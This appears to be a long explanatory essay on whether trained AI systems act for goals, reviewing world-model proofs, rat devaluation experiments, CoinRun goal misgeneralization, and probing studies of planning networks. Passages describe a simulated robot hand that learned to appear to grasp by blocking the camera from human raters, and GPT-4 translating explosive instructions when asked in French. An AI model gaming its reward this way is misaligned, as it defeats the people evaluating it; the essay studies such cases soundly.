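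Ward and colleagues concede that the behavioural version of their definition may ascribe intentions to any system that adapts its behaviour. It can also mislead when an intervention changes more than one thing. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive when they asked it to. It refused when they named the explosive and added that the user already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. But the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

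The definition takes a decision as given and works out which of its outcomes the agent intended. Davidson's climber loosens his grip because a thought unnerves him, and it is unclear whether he made a decision. The definition can't settle that question, even with full knowledge of his beliefs.

### A proof that capable agents contain a model

Davidson's account also requires a belief, and a Q-value does not separate how likely a result is from how much it is worth. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal representation of the world, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a limit to this in *General agents contain world models*. They show that an agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. By a model they mean approximate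 transition probabilities, the chances that an action in a given situation leads to each possible next situation.

Their proof makes the following assumptions:

- **Environment:** there are finitely many situations and at least two actions. The agent sees the situation fully and can get from any situation to any other. The transition probabilities depend only on the present situation and action, and never change.
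- **Agent:** it takes in a goal and what has happened so far, and outputs an action without any randomness.
- **Goals:** each is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- **Competence:** for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A δ of 0 means that it is perfect, and a δ of 1 that it may always fail.

The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent learned or what is inside it. The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose a push frees an object from the wall with probability 0.7, and an experimenter wants to find this number. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. Over ten pushes, each starting with the object at the wall, the object must come free either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The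 agent can't make a push more likely to work, so it does best to pursue the likelier alternative, and the experimenter can tell from its actions which one it pursues.

With *r* at 6, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so a perfect agent pursues that outcome. With *r* at 7, the chance of more than seven is only 0.38, so it switches to the other alternative. A switch at 7 out of 10 indicates a probability of about 0.7. The experimenter obtains the whole model by repeating this for every situation, action and result.

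An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated probability, whose true value is P, is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a P of 0.5 this gives the following limits.

| Sub-goals in the longest goals (n) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

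The limit on the model's error shrinks as the agent becomes more competent and its goals become longer. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must contain an accurate model if it does so over a thousand sub-goals. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit with 101 sub-goals and a δ of 0.1 is about 0.015. That is more than the event's probability, so the agent need not have learned that the event ever happens.

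Richens and colleagues tested a simplified form of the procedure in a random artificial environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent, choosing between two pushes, needs to know only which is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.4, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on immediate goals places no informative bound on the transition probabilities. Such an agent may still have a model. Pinto and Gupta's Baxter robot chose one grasp per attempt,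 and they had trained its network to predict whether a grasp would succeed.

The theorem does not cover the 2018 robot, for a different reason. The robot learned to act over several steps, but only for one goal, and nobody can instruct it to free an object at most six times out of ten. Its camera also shows only part of the situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to the cases named in its title, and requires an agent to master only goals that combine two sub-goals. Newer robots that follow written instructions are closer to the agent in the proof, but success at a few household tasks is far short of the competence the proof assumes.

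For an agent that qualifies, the procedure can separate how likely an outcome is from how much the agent values it, because the experimenter sets the goal and the agent's choices then depend on how likely the alternatives are. The result is something like the content of a belief. But in the proof, this content is derived from the policy, which amounts to a complete list of what the agent would do. Similarly, a bus driver can keep to a timetable without knowing the distance between two stops, even though someone could roughly work out that distance from the timetable. A huge table giving the right action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem, although looking up an entry involves no prediction.

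Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown that an agent uses its model, for planning or anything else, and that they make no claim about what the agent knows. The proof also gives no evidence about whether the agent is aware of the model. The model could provide a reason for the push, in Davidson's sense, only if it helped cause the push, and two systems with the same policy can differ in whether their models do this.

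## Behavioural tests of whether a learned action is done for a goal

Two systems can behave identically even if only one acts because of the results it expects. Psychologists faced this problem with rats decades before it arose with robots. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects a food pellet and wants one, or because food has followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on the expected result and on what that result is now worth. They call it a habit if the surroundings trigger it regardless of what the result is worth.

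Both explanations predict the same pressing as long as the lever delivers food the rat likes. Their predictions differ if the food loses its value after the rat has learned to press, provided the rat discovers this away from the lever. This procedure is called outcome devaluation.

### Devaluing a rat's food

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and gave them another type whether or not they pressed. They then put some of the rats off the food they had worked for, and the others off the free food, by making them ill after they ate it. Injections of lithium chloride caused the illness, and the rats ate less of the food over several such pairings (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

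All the rats had learned to press, had eaten both foods and had been ill, so the two groups differed only in which food now repelled them. When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer delivered anything. Those with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. If the sight of the lever alone had triggered the pressing, the two groups should have pressed equally often. The test had to withhold the food because a rat acting from habit could also have learned to stop if each press had brought it something disgusting.

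The amount of practice is a poor guide to whether an action has become a habit. Adams reported in 1982 that rats given much more training kept pressing a lever after the reward was devalued, and many psychologists concluded that practice turns actions into habits. But Colwill and Rescorla found in 1985 that rats' responses remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, rewarded rats after a fixed or varying number of presses and found that goal-directed control persisted after overtraining and even appeared to increase.

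Balleine and colleagues tested rats on a two-step task, much like the robot's push and grasp. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the same actions in the opposite order, and in one session this sequence earned them sugar solution. Half received the injection immediately afterwards and the others six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test the next day, without sugar, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others but the first action just as often.

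In a further experiment, some rats tasted the sugar again after their illness and before the test, and they then performed the first action less often too. This suggests that the first action, like the second, was not a habit. Balleine and colleagues argue that a rat must taste the sugar and discover that it now dislikes it before the dislike can affect the earlier step. A rat can therefore fail a devaluation test because the experimenters have not yet changed what it wants.

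### A belief and a desire

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defended a standard they had set in 1990 for calling an animal's action intentional. It has two conditions:

1. The action depends on a belief about what the action causes. If the action stops causing that result, the animal should change what it does.
2. The action depends on a desire for that result. If the result loses its value, the animal should stop, as in the devaluation experiments.

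In a later definition, quoted in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, Dickinson adds that the two states must interact in a way that makes the action a sensible means to the goal. This definition is close to Davidson's account of acting for a reason, but its tests do not require the animal to speak.

Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the belief condition. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then arranged that each peck cancelled the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, but when food followed the signal again, it resumed. It went through this cycle twice over 40 trials. Slowness to learn that holding back worked better does not fully explain this, because getting food by holding back revived the pecking each time.

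A Q-learning system would handle this task better than the pigeon. It stores separate values for pecking and for holding back, and food that arrives after it holds back doesn't raise the value of pecking. But it would learn to hold back by trying both, so its success would show that it is sensitive to the past results of its actions, not that it has a belief about what those actions cause.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, and that the tests neglected the animal's evolutionary history. Heyes and Dickinson accepted the first point and gave an example. Making a rat thirsty instead of hungry changes how it works for sugar solution only if it has previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rat had no desire for the sugar. But Heyes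 and Dickinson thought researchers also had to specify when an intentional explanation is unacceptable, since people are tempted to give one even for sunflowers turning towards the light.

Evolution fits an animal's behaviour to its usual surroundings, so the behaviour will look rational there even if no belief or desire is behind it. Training likewise fits a robot's behaviour to the bin in which it practises. In both cases, only unusual circumstances, in which actions no longer have their normal results, can reveal whether beliefs and desires guide the behaviour.

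### The same test on the robot

After long training, the robot that learned to push an object away from the wall and then grasp it has stored values near 1 for the grasp and 0.9 for the push. A grasp at the wall, which always fails, has a value of 0. Engineers then change the reward for holding an object to −1. They place objects in the robot's gripper by hand and give it the new reward, so that it learns about the change without practising the grasp.

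A model-free robot will still push. Q-learning updates an action's value only after the robot takes that action, and the robot has neither pushed nor grasped since the change, so the values are still 0.9 for pushing and 0 for grasping.

A model-based robot recalculates the value of the push. It predicts that a push will free the object, that the next grasp will succeed, and that holding the object will give a reward of −1. With the discount factor of 0.9, the push is now worth 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. A failed grasp at the wall is worth 0, so the robot stops pushing.

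| Robot | Value of the push before the change | Value of the push after the change | Does it push? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Model-based | 0.9 | −0.9 | No |

(The calculation assumes that the robot can only grasp once the object is free. If it could also leave the object alone, the push would be worth 0 and the robot would have nothing to gain by it.)

Both robots solved the original task equally well, so no number of successful grasps could have distinguished them. The difference in their behaviour would also disappear if the engineers let the robots practise again. With a learning rate of 0.5, the model-free robot's value for the push would stay at 0.9 after the first unwanted pick-up, drop to 0.45 after the second and 0 after the third, and become negative after the fourth. By then neither robot would push, so an observer who arrived at that point would see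 no difference between them.

The model-based robot therefore keeps its predictions separate from its values, as Davidson's account requires, and engineers can change either one alone.

This test is unnecessary for the 2018 grasping robot once its training has stopped, because the result can be predicted from its design. Its reward came from a separate program and never appeared in the camera image, so its network cannot detect that holding objects has become bad, and the robot would go on grasping. The test is more informative for systems whose design leaves the result open. These may include some networks that came from model-free training, since such networks sometimes seem to develop planning on their own.

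### The coin at the end of the level

Changing a game after training has sometimes revealed behaviour that success in training had hidden. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the character generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the hazards.

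Other researchers obtained the same result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the character typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since running right often leads into the coin by accident. The standard agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

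This outcome depends on where the coin is placed during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the replication, training with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level was enough for the character to find them anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues describe the original agent as pursuing the wrong goal. The character could have been heading right or heading for the wall, and further experiments suggested it was heading right. But the network's critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to substitute a location for the coin instead of a direction. The "wrong goal" therefore summarises the character's movements and does not describe every part of the network.

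Another possibility is that the agent had no goal. A rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way" would produce competent play without representing any destination. To exclude such cases, Langosco and colleagues count a failure as pursuit of a wrong goal only if the behaviour is more probable if the system is maximising some reward than if it is following a fixed policy with no objective. They calculated these probabilities explicitly only for a simple grid world, so it is plausible that the CoinRun agent pursued a wrong goal, but they did not establish this by their own criterion.

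On Butlin's account, a system's goal is whatever its training rewarded, so the agent's goal was the coin all along, and it failed by its own standard when it ran past. By Heyes and Dickinson's criterion, there is no evidence that the agent wanted either the coin or the end of the level, because nobody tested whether its behaviour changed when either one lost its value. The agent's movements are compatible with all these verdicts.

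Another of their games comes closer to a devaluation test. The character collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The character still routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Keys had acquired value because they opened chests, and the surplus keys kept that value even though they had no use. This behaviour is consistent with a habit, but equally consistent with the character having keys as a goal.

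### The hand in front of the camera

In 2017, OpenAI described a case that resembles CoinRun but has a different cause. People watched clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and chose the clips that looked better. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping.

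In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The hand was trained with the wrong reward, which measured how the hand looked from one angle. It did what its training rewarded, so on Butlin's account it achieved its goal, but its trainers had specified a goal they did not want.

The hand's behaviour gives no evidence that it tricked its judges, which would require a belief about what they could see and a desire for their approval. A movement that happened to look good would have earned reward and become more frequent without either. Moving the camera would be a first test. If the hand blocked the new line of sight without further training, it would be tracking the viewpoint, but if it stayed where it was, it would be repeating a rewarded position. The test would be fair only if the system received information about where the camera was.

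### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, by changing its surroundings and examining what happened inside it. The model received a grid of text symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and a goal. It reasoned in writing and then moved one square up, down, left or right.

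The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like. Each combination of size and wall density had ten grids, with ten attempts at each. A route-finding program found the shortest routes, and a move counted as correct if it lay on one of them. The share of correct moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the densest.

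Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, which left the grids equally difficult. None of these changes made a significant difference over 300 pairs of grids. Unlike the CoinRun agent, the model had therefore not learned to favour one direction.

Other grids contained a key. In one type, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch the key first. In another, there was no door, so the key was useless. A third type had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them.

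| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 100% |
| No door, key useless | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equal routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | not applicable |

The model fetched the key whenever it needed it. When the key was useless, the model usually left it alone, but 75% of its incorrect moves were towards the key. When there were two equal routes, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. Its lower success rate there could easily be due to chance, with 100 pairs of attempts. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the instructions competed with an association from the model's training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The model did far better than the agent that hoarded keys, but its behaviour did not depend only on the goal in its instructions.

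The second half of the study used probes, small classifiers trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. A model that makes a wrong move because it has misread the grid may still be pursuing the goal, so Arghal and colleagues used probes to find what the model's activity indicated about each square, and combined the results into a map. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% in 11 × 11 grids. It was poor at identifying walls and blurred the positions of the model and the goal, but its best guesses for those two positions were on average less than two squares off, even in the largest grids.

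When Arghal and colleagues judged the model's moves by this map, 82.5% were correct on average. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the map. They conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a wrong move will fit an inaccurate map fairly often by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the map, with about 87% fitting the real grid on average across grid sizes. Of the moves that were wrong on the map, between 61.1% and 86.6% were right in the real grid, depending on grid size. The map evidently lacks information that the model used, so it is a poor record of what the model "believed". Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several possible positions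 for the model and the goal, but each extra position gives a move another chance to count as correct.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activity. It was right about the next move 66.49% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Its best result for getting the next five moves right in order was 7.3%, using activity from before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Guesses based only on the fact that routes often run straight would also beat random guessing, so the longer predictions are only modest evidence of a plan.

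To find out whether this activity influenced the model's choices, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of it with activity from a similar grid in which the start or the goal had moved. A network processes its input in a series of layers, and replacing the activity in a single layer changed the chosen move in none of 456 runs. Replacing it in all layers at once did change the move, but that replaces everything the network computes about the grid. This is close to giving it a different grid, so it reveals little about how the network chooses. The probes show that the network contains information about the goal, but not that the model acts on the particular activity they measure.

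### Failing with a goal, passing without one

Failure in such tests may only mean that a system lacks the ability. GPT-OSS-20B made more mistakes in dense mazes, but that doesn't imply it was less goal-directed there. When Arghal and colleagues hid most of the grid until the model came near, the model walked into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. Adams and Dickinson dealt with a similar problem by making both groups of rats ill, so that weakness after illness could not explain why one group pressed the lever less. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed measuring a language model's goal-directedness relative to its abilities, and found that this measure differed from plain performance.

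A system can also pass these tests too easily if its goal is one of its inputs. GPT-OSS-20B received instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and a grid that marked where the goal was. The route-finding program that supplied the correct answers also takes its goal as an input. It would have scored perfectly on every behavioural test in the study, but few people would say that it wants to reach the goal.

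The same problem can affect a devaluation test. Suppose engineers train a model-free robot on two versions of its task. Holding an object earns 1 when a lamp in view is green and −1 when it is red, and the network learns separate values for the two colours. When the lamp turns red, the robot stops pushing at once, as a goal-directed robot would, but it does so by switching to another set of stored values, without predicting anything. A fair test needs a change that the robot has not already learned to respond to in training.

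A person who agrees to fetch a parcel also gets the goal from someone else, but can usually connect the errand with other things they know. If they hear that the parcel has already arrived, they don't go, even if nobody taught them what to do in that case. A language model might do the same, and one would then have to ask how.

### A devaluation test for machines

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation experiment on a language-model agent, which they have not run. They designed it to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people, not to test whether machines have agency, but it covers both of Heyes and Dickinson's conditions.

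Claire Gillan and colleagues tested patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who learned rewarded responses as well as healthy people did but knew less about which response earned which outcome. When told that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than healthy people did. This could mean that their goal-directed control is weak or that their habits are too strong. The second explanation fits badly with five failed attempts by Sanne de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy people through overtraining.

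In the proposed experiment, an agent learns from rewards which response to give to each cue. The experimenters train one copy briefly and an identical copy for a long time. They then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or by telling the agent that the outcome is worthless. They test the agent without feedback, for the same reason that Adams and Dickinson used a lever that delivered no food. They also check whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome, and they silence the internal pathway that leads directly from cue to response.

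| If the agent keeps responding for a worthless outcome | Weak goal-directed control predicts | Excess habit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of long training | Little difference from brief training | Only the agent with long training persists |
| Knowledge of which response earns what | Impaired | Intact |
| Effect of silencing the cue-to-response pathway | The agent still persists | The agent stops |

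The last row is the most useful for the question of agency. If an agent persisted but stopped once the direct pathway was silent, it would have had a goal-directed process all along, with a habit overriding it. Its behaviour alone would have suggested it had no such process.

Behavioural tests are harder to interpret in language models than in rats, because the models have learned from text that describes how people behave. A model told that an outcome is worthless may stop taking the action that produces it because people in stories do the same. Schulz and Scheuber propose checking for this by asking models from other companies to predict the result. If those models predict it correctly, the experiment can't show whether the tested model has the process in question or is continuing a familiar kind of text. They tried this on an earlier study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire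 rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted both changes and their approximate size.

A suggested test for agents changed by training is to describe the whole training history to an untrained copy. If the copy behaves the same way, reading about the training would explain the result as well as the training does. Neither this test nor the earlier one can show that a process is absent. People also tend to stop working for worthless rewards, and we don't doubt that they have desires just because their behaviour is easy to predict.

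Schulz and Scheuber point out that devaluation tasks are so simple that a system can solve them in many ways. They therefore rely more on silencing the habit pathway than on what the agent does beforehand. Silencing the pathway leaves the input unchanged, so a description in the input cannot explain any change that follows. But experimenters can silence a habit only if it occupies a separate part of the network, and in current networks the parts are usually entangled.

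## Looking inside trained networks for plans and reasons

The two robots in the devaluation example did their task equally well, but only one predicted where a push would lead. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, treats this as a difference in the kind of agency a system has. He argues that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that search forward through a model of their environment have a further form, which "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

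### Reasons without reflection

By a reason, Butlin means a fact that counts in favour of an action, given the agent's goals. For Davidson, a reason is a desire together with a belief, but here it is something in the world. If a push will free an object from the wall, that fact counts in favour of pushing for any system whose goal is to pick the object up. The fact holds whether or not the system represents it, so acting for the reason takes more than doing what the fact supports. The argument, which Dung also reports, goes as follows:

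1. A model-based learner represents which situations its actions are likely to lead to, and how valuable those situations are.
2. It uses both kinds of information to choose an action.
3. If an action leads to a valuable situation, that fact counts in favour of the action, given the system's goals.
4. The learner therefore represents facts that count in favour of its actions and acts on them, which is what acting for a reason is.

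The model-free robot also pushes when a push will free the object, but its stored value for the push doesn't represent that the push will free the object. The robot therefore does what there is reason to do, but not for that reason.

Dung worries that this standard is too permissive. When a person reaches for a cup, her brain predicts the results of possible arm movements using representations that she can't reflect on or consciously experience. If choosing by predicted results were enough, those hidden calculations might count as intentional action. He concludes that a reason has to belong to the whole system, not just to some process inside it. The objection is weaker against a simple robot, which has no wider mind for the calculation to be hidden from, but such a robot also has nothing that could consider the calculation.

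*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024), which Butlin co-wrote, distinguishes three levels of agency. An intentional agent has states that represent how things are, how they ought to be and what to do, which together produce its behaviour. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions. A rational agent can ask whether these attitudes are justified and adopt principles to act on. Forward search provides at most something like the first level. The robot can find that a push leads to a worse outcome, but it can't question the measure it uses to compare outcomes. A person clearing a table can decide that the job isn't worth the noise, stop, and tell somebody why.

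*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) gives prediction a larger role than Butlin does. It defines agency as the ability to model what would result from one's actions, so a robot that only compares stored values would not be an agent at all. On either view, a system's status as an agent depends on how it makes its choices. If engineers wrote the search, they can learn this by reading the program. They can't rely on the label "model-free" for a trained network, because it describes only what people built into the system, not what the system learned in training.

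### A box-pushing network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The character can't pull boxes, so a player who doesn't look ahead soon gets one stuck in the wrong corner, which makes the puzzle unsolvable.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a type of network called DRC on this game. It had no built-in model of the game or search procedure, but it rivalled systems that had both. It also solved more puzzles when it had time to compute before its first move. Planning would explain that improvement, but so would a complicated set of learned rules that needs time to produce an answer.

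Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network trained by model-free reinforcement learning to find out whether it plans. For a system to count as planning, they required that it form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, that it evaluate those plans by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does.

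The network's design made the search easier because each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The network updates these numbers three times before each move and carries them over to the next. Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of local facts about squares. They trained one set of probes to read the direction from which the character would next step onto a square, and another to read the direction in which a box would next leave it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depended on what the network did later in the game, so the researchers could only fill it in afterwards.

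A probe that read only the 32 numbers for one square had 160 adjustable weights, too few to work out a route by itself. On 1,000 games not used to train them, the probes did far better than similar probes that read the raw board. The raw-board probes were easy to beat, because one square, or even the nine squares around it, contains little information about distant walls and targets. The result still shows that the network had collected information from elsewhere on the board and stored it at the square where it applied.

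The readings, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow was sometimes missing. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some games, the arrows first followed an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one. In others, a box's route changed to a different target.

Those are selected examples, so Bush and colleagues also measured the effect of extra time. They held the character still for five moves at the start of 1,000 games, and the probes' readings matched its later behaviour more and more closely. This shows that the plan settled, but not necessarily that it improved, as they describe it, because a network that settled on a bad route would also become more predictable. Their interpretation is supported by another result from early in training, when the better the probes could read the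 network's future moves, the more additional puzzles it solved when given extra time.

To test the third condition, the researchers changed the network's plan. Each probe had learned a pattern of 32 numbers for each of its answers, and adding the "never" pattern to a square's activity makes the network represent that nothing will pass through that square. They built 200 puzzles in which the character could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. In each, they added "never" along the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route, which it would not normally take. As a control, they added patterns of similar strength from untrained, random probes.

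| Layer changed | Character's route: learned patterns | Character's route: random patterns | Box's route: learned patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets, so merely disturbing the short route can be enough to send the character the other way. The result for boxes in the third layer is the hardest to explain this way. It also matters that the researchers inserted only one arrow of the long route and the network computed the rest.

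The second condition, evaluation, has the weakest support in that study, because the evidence is mainly examples of routes being abandoned. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) provided much of the missing evidence by studying the weights of a separately trained DRC network. They often didn't need probes, because single channels (one of the 32 numbers, across all squares) stood for facts such as "a box here will go right". The weights connecting these channels extend a route one square at a time in the direction of the push, and so encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game. Where a route meets an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Conflicting routes suppress each other until only the strongest is left.

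This gives "evaluation" a definite meaning. A route that runs into a wall loses because the weights encode where the pushes would take the box. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted from this account that strengthening the weights that extend routes would stabilise longer routes. When they multiplied those weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. They found similar structures in four more networks.

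By Butlin's standard, the Sokoban network plausibly acts for reasons. It represents where a push will take a box, and it pushes because of that. Its goal is much less flexible than its predictions. If engineers made the goal worthless, the network would keep pushing because, like the 2018 grasping robot, it has no input that would show the change. It therefore has something like the belief that Heyes and Dickinson's test of intentional action requires, but we can't test whether it has the desire. Butlin can reply that facts count in favour of an action given whatever goals the system has, even goals it can't lose.

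Plans are also unusually easy to look for in Sokoban, because its rules are local and the network's activity is laid out like the board. The grasping robot's camera images have no squares that a plan could be matched to. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a second game, but say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

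### Information that a network contains but does not use

A probe can mislead by computing information that the network itself does not represent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about a network that had learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the position of every piece from the network's activity, but they were complex enough that they might have computed the positions from the moves. Simpler probes later succeeded too, once researchers used them to classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Researchers also edited the network's internal representation of the board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one.

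Second, a network may contain the information but not use it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a clear case of this in language models that complete rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", the second might end in "night". In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the rhyming word much better from the model's activity at the line break than from its activity at the first words of the new line. It looked as if the models chose a rhyme before starting the line.

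Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which replaces the activity at one point in a network with activity from a run on a different input. They replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, up to 63% of the completed lines switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did. Those two models switched only when the researchers replaced the activity at the last word of the first line, so they evidently go back to "fright" for the rhyme. All three models can write couplets and all three contain the information at the line break, but only one of them relies on it there. (The 63% comes from five pairs of prompts, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 48% and 78%.)

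The same study shows that an intervention with no effect can be misleading. Replacing the output of any single attention head, a component that moves information between words, had no measurable effect in Gemma-3-27B, but replacing the outputs of five together switched 46% of the lines. Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in a language model one layer at a time and saw no change in its moves through a maze, perhaps only because the model stored the information in several places.

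These problems weaken the case for planning in ForageWorld. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues built this simulated landscape to study model-free agents as if they were foraging animals (*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, 2025). The agent sees only a small part of a 96 × 96 grid. To survive, it must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. It first explores in widening loops and then returns to places where it has fed, favouring those that have fewer predators and that it visited more recently. A simple decoder could use the agent's internal activity to estimate where it would be 50 to 100 steps later, and did so more accurately than a guess based on how far it usually moves.

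An agent that walked a regular circuit would allow the same kind of prediction without planning anything. The study relies on decoding and behaviour, and the researchers did not edit the decoded position to see whether the agent would then head somewhere else. They had also trained the network to report its current position, and without that extra training the decoder did no better than chance, so the information did not come from reward alone. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim by Simmons-Edler and colleagues that planning-like behaviour arose "purely through emergent dynamics". The agent did lose some of its skill in large arenas without the extra training, so information about its position probably helped it, but having that information is not the same as planning where to go.

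### Looking ahead in chess

Chess programs usually look ahead by searching through thousands of positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the program Leela Chess Zero, without its search. The network takes in one position and produces a probability for every legal move in a single pass, yet it still plays very strongly.

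Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. They made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they copied Leela's internal activity on the changed position into its run on the original, one square at a time.

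Patching the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. In the tenth of 15 layers, it reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the changed square and the square where the first move lands, patching the most influential of the other 61 squares reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average. The network only had to output the first move, but it was using information about the second to choose it.

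The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the square where the player's second move lands to the square where the first move lands. Cutting this connection, one of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

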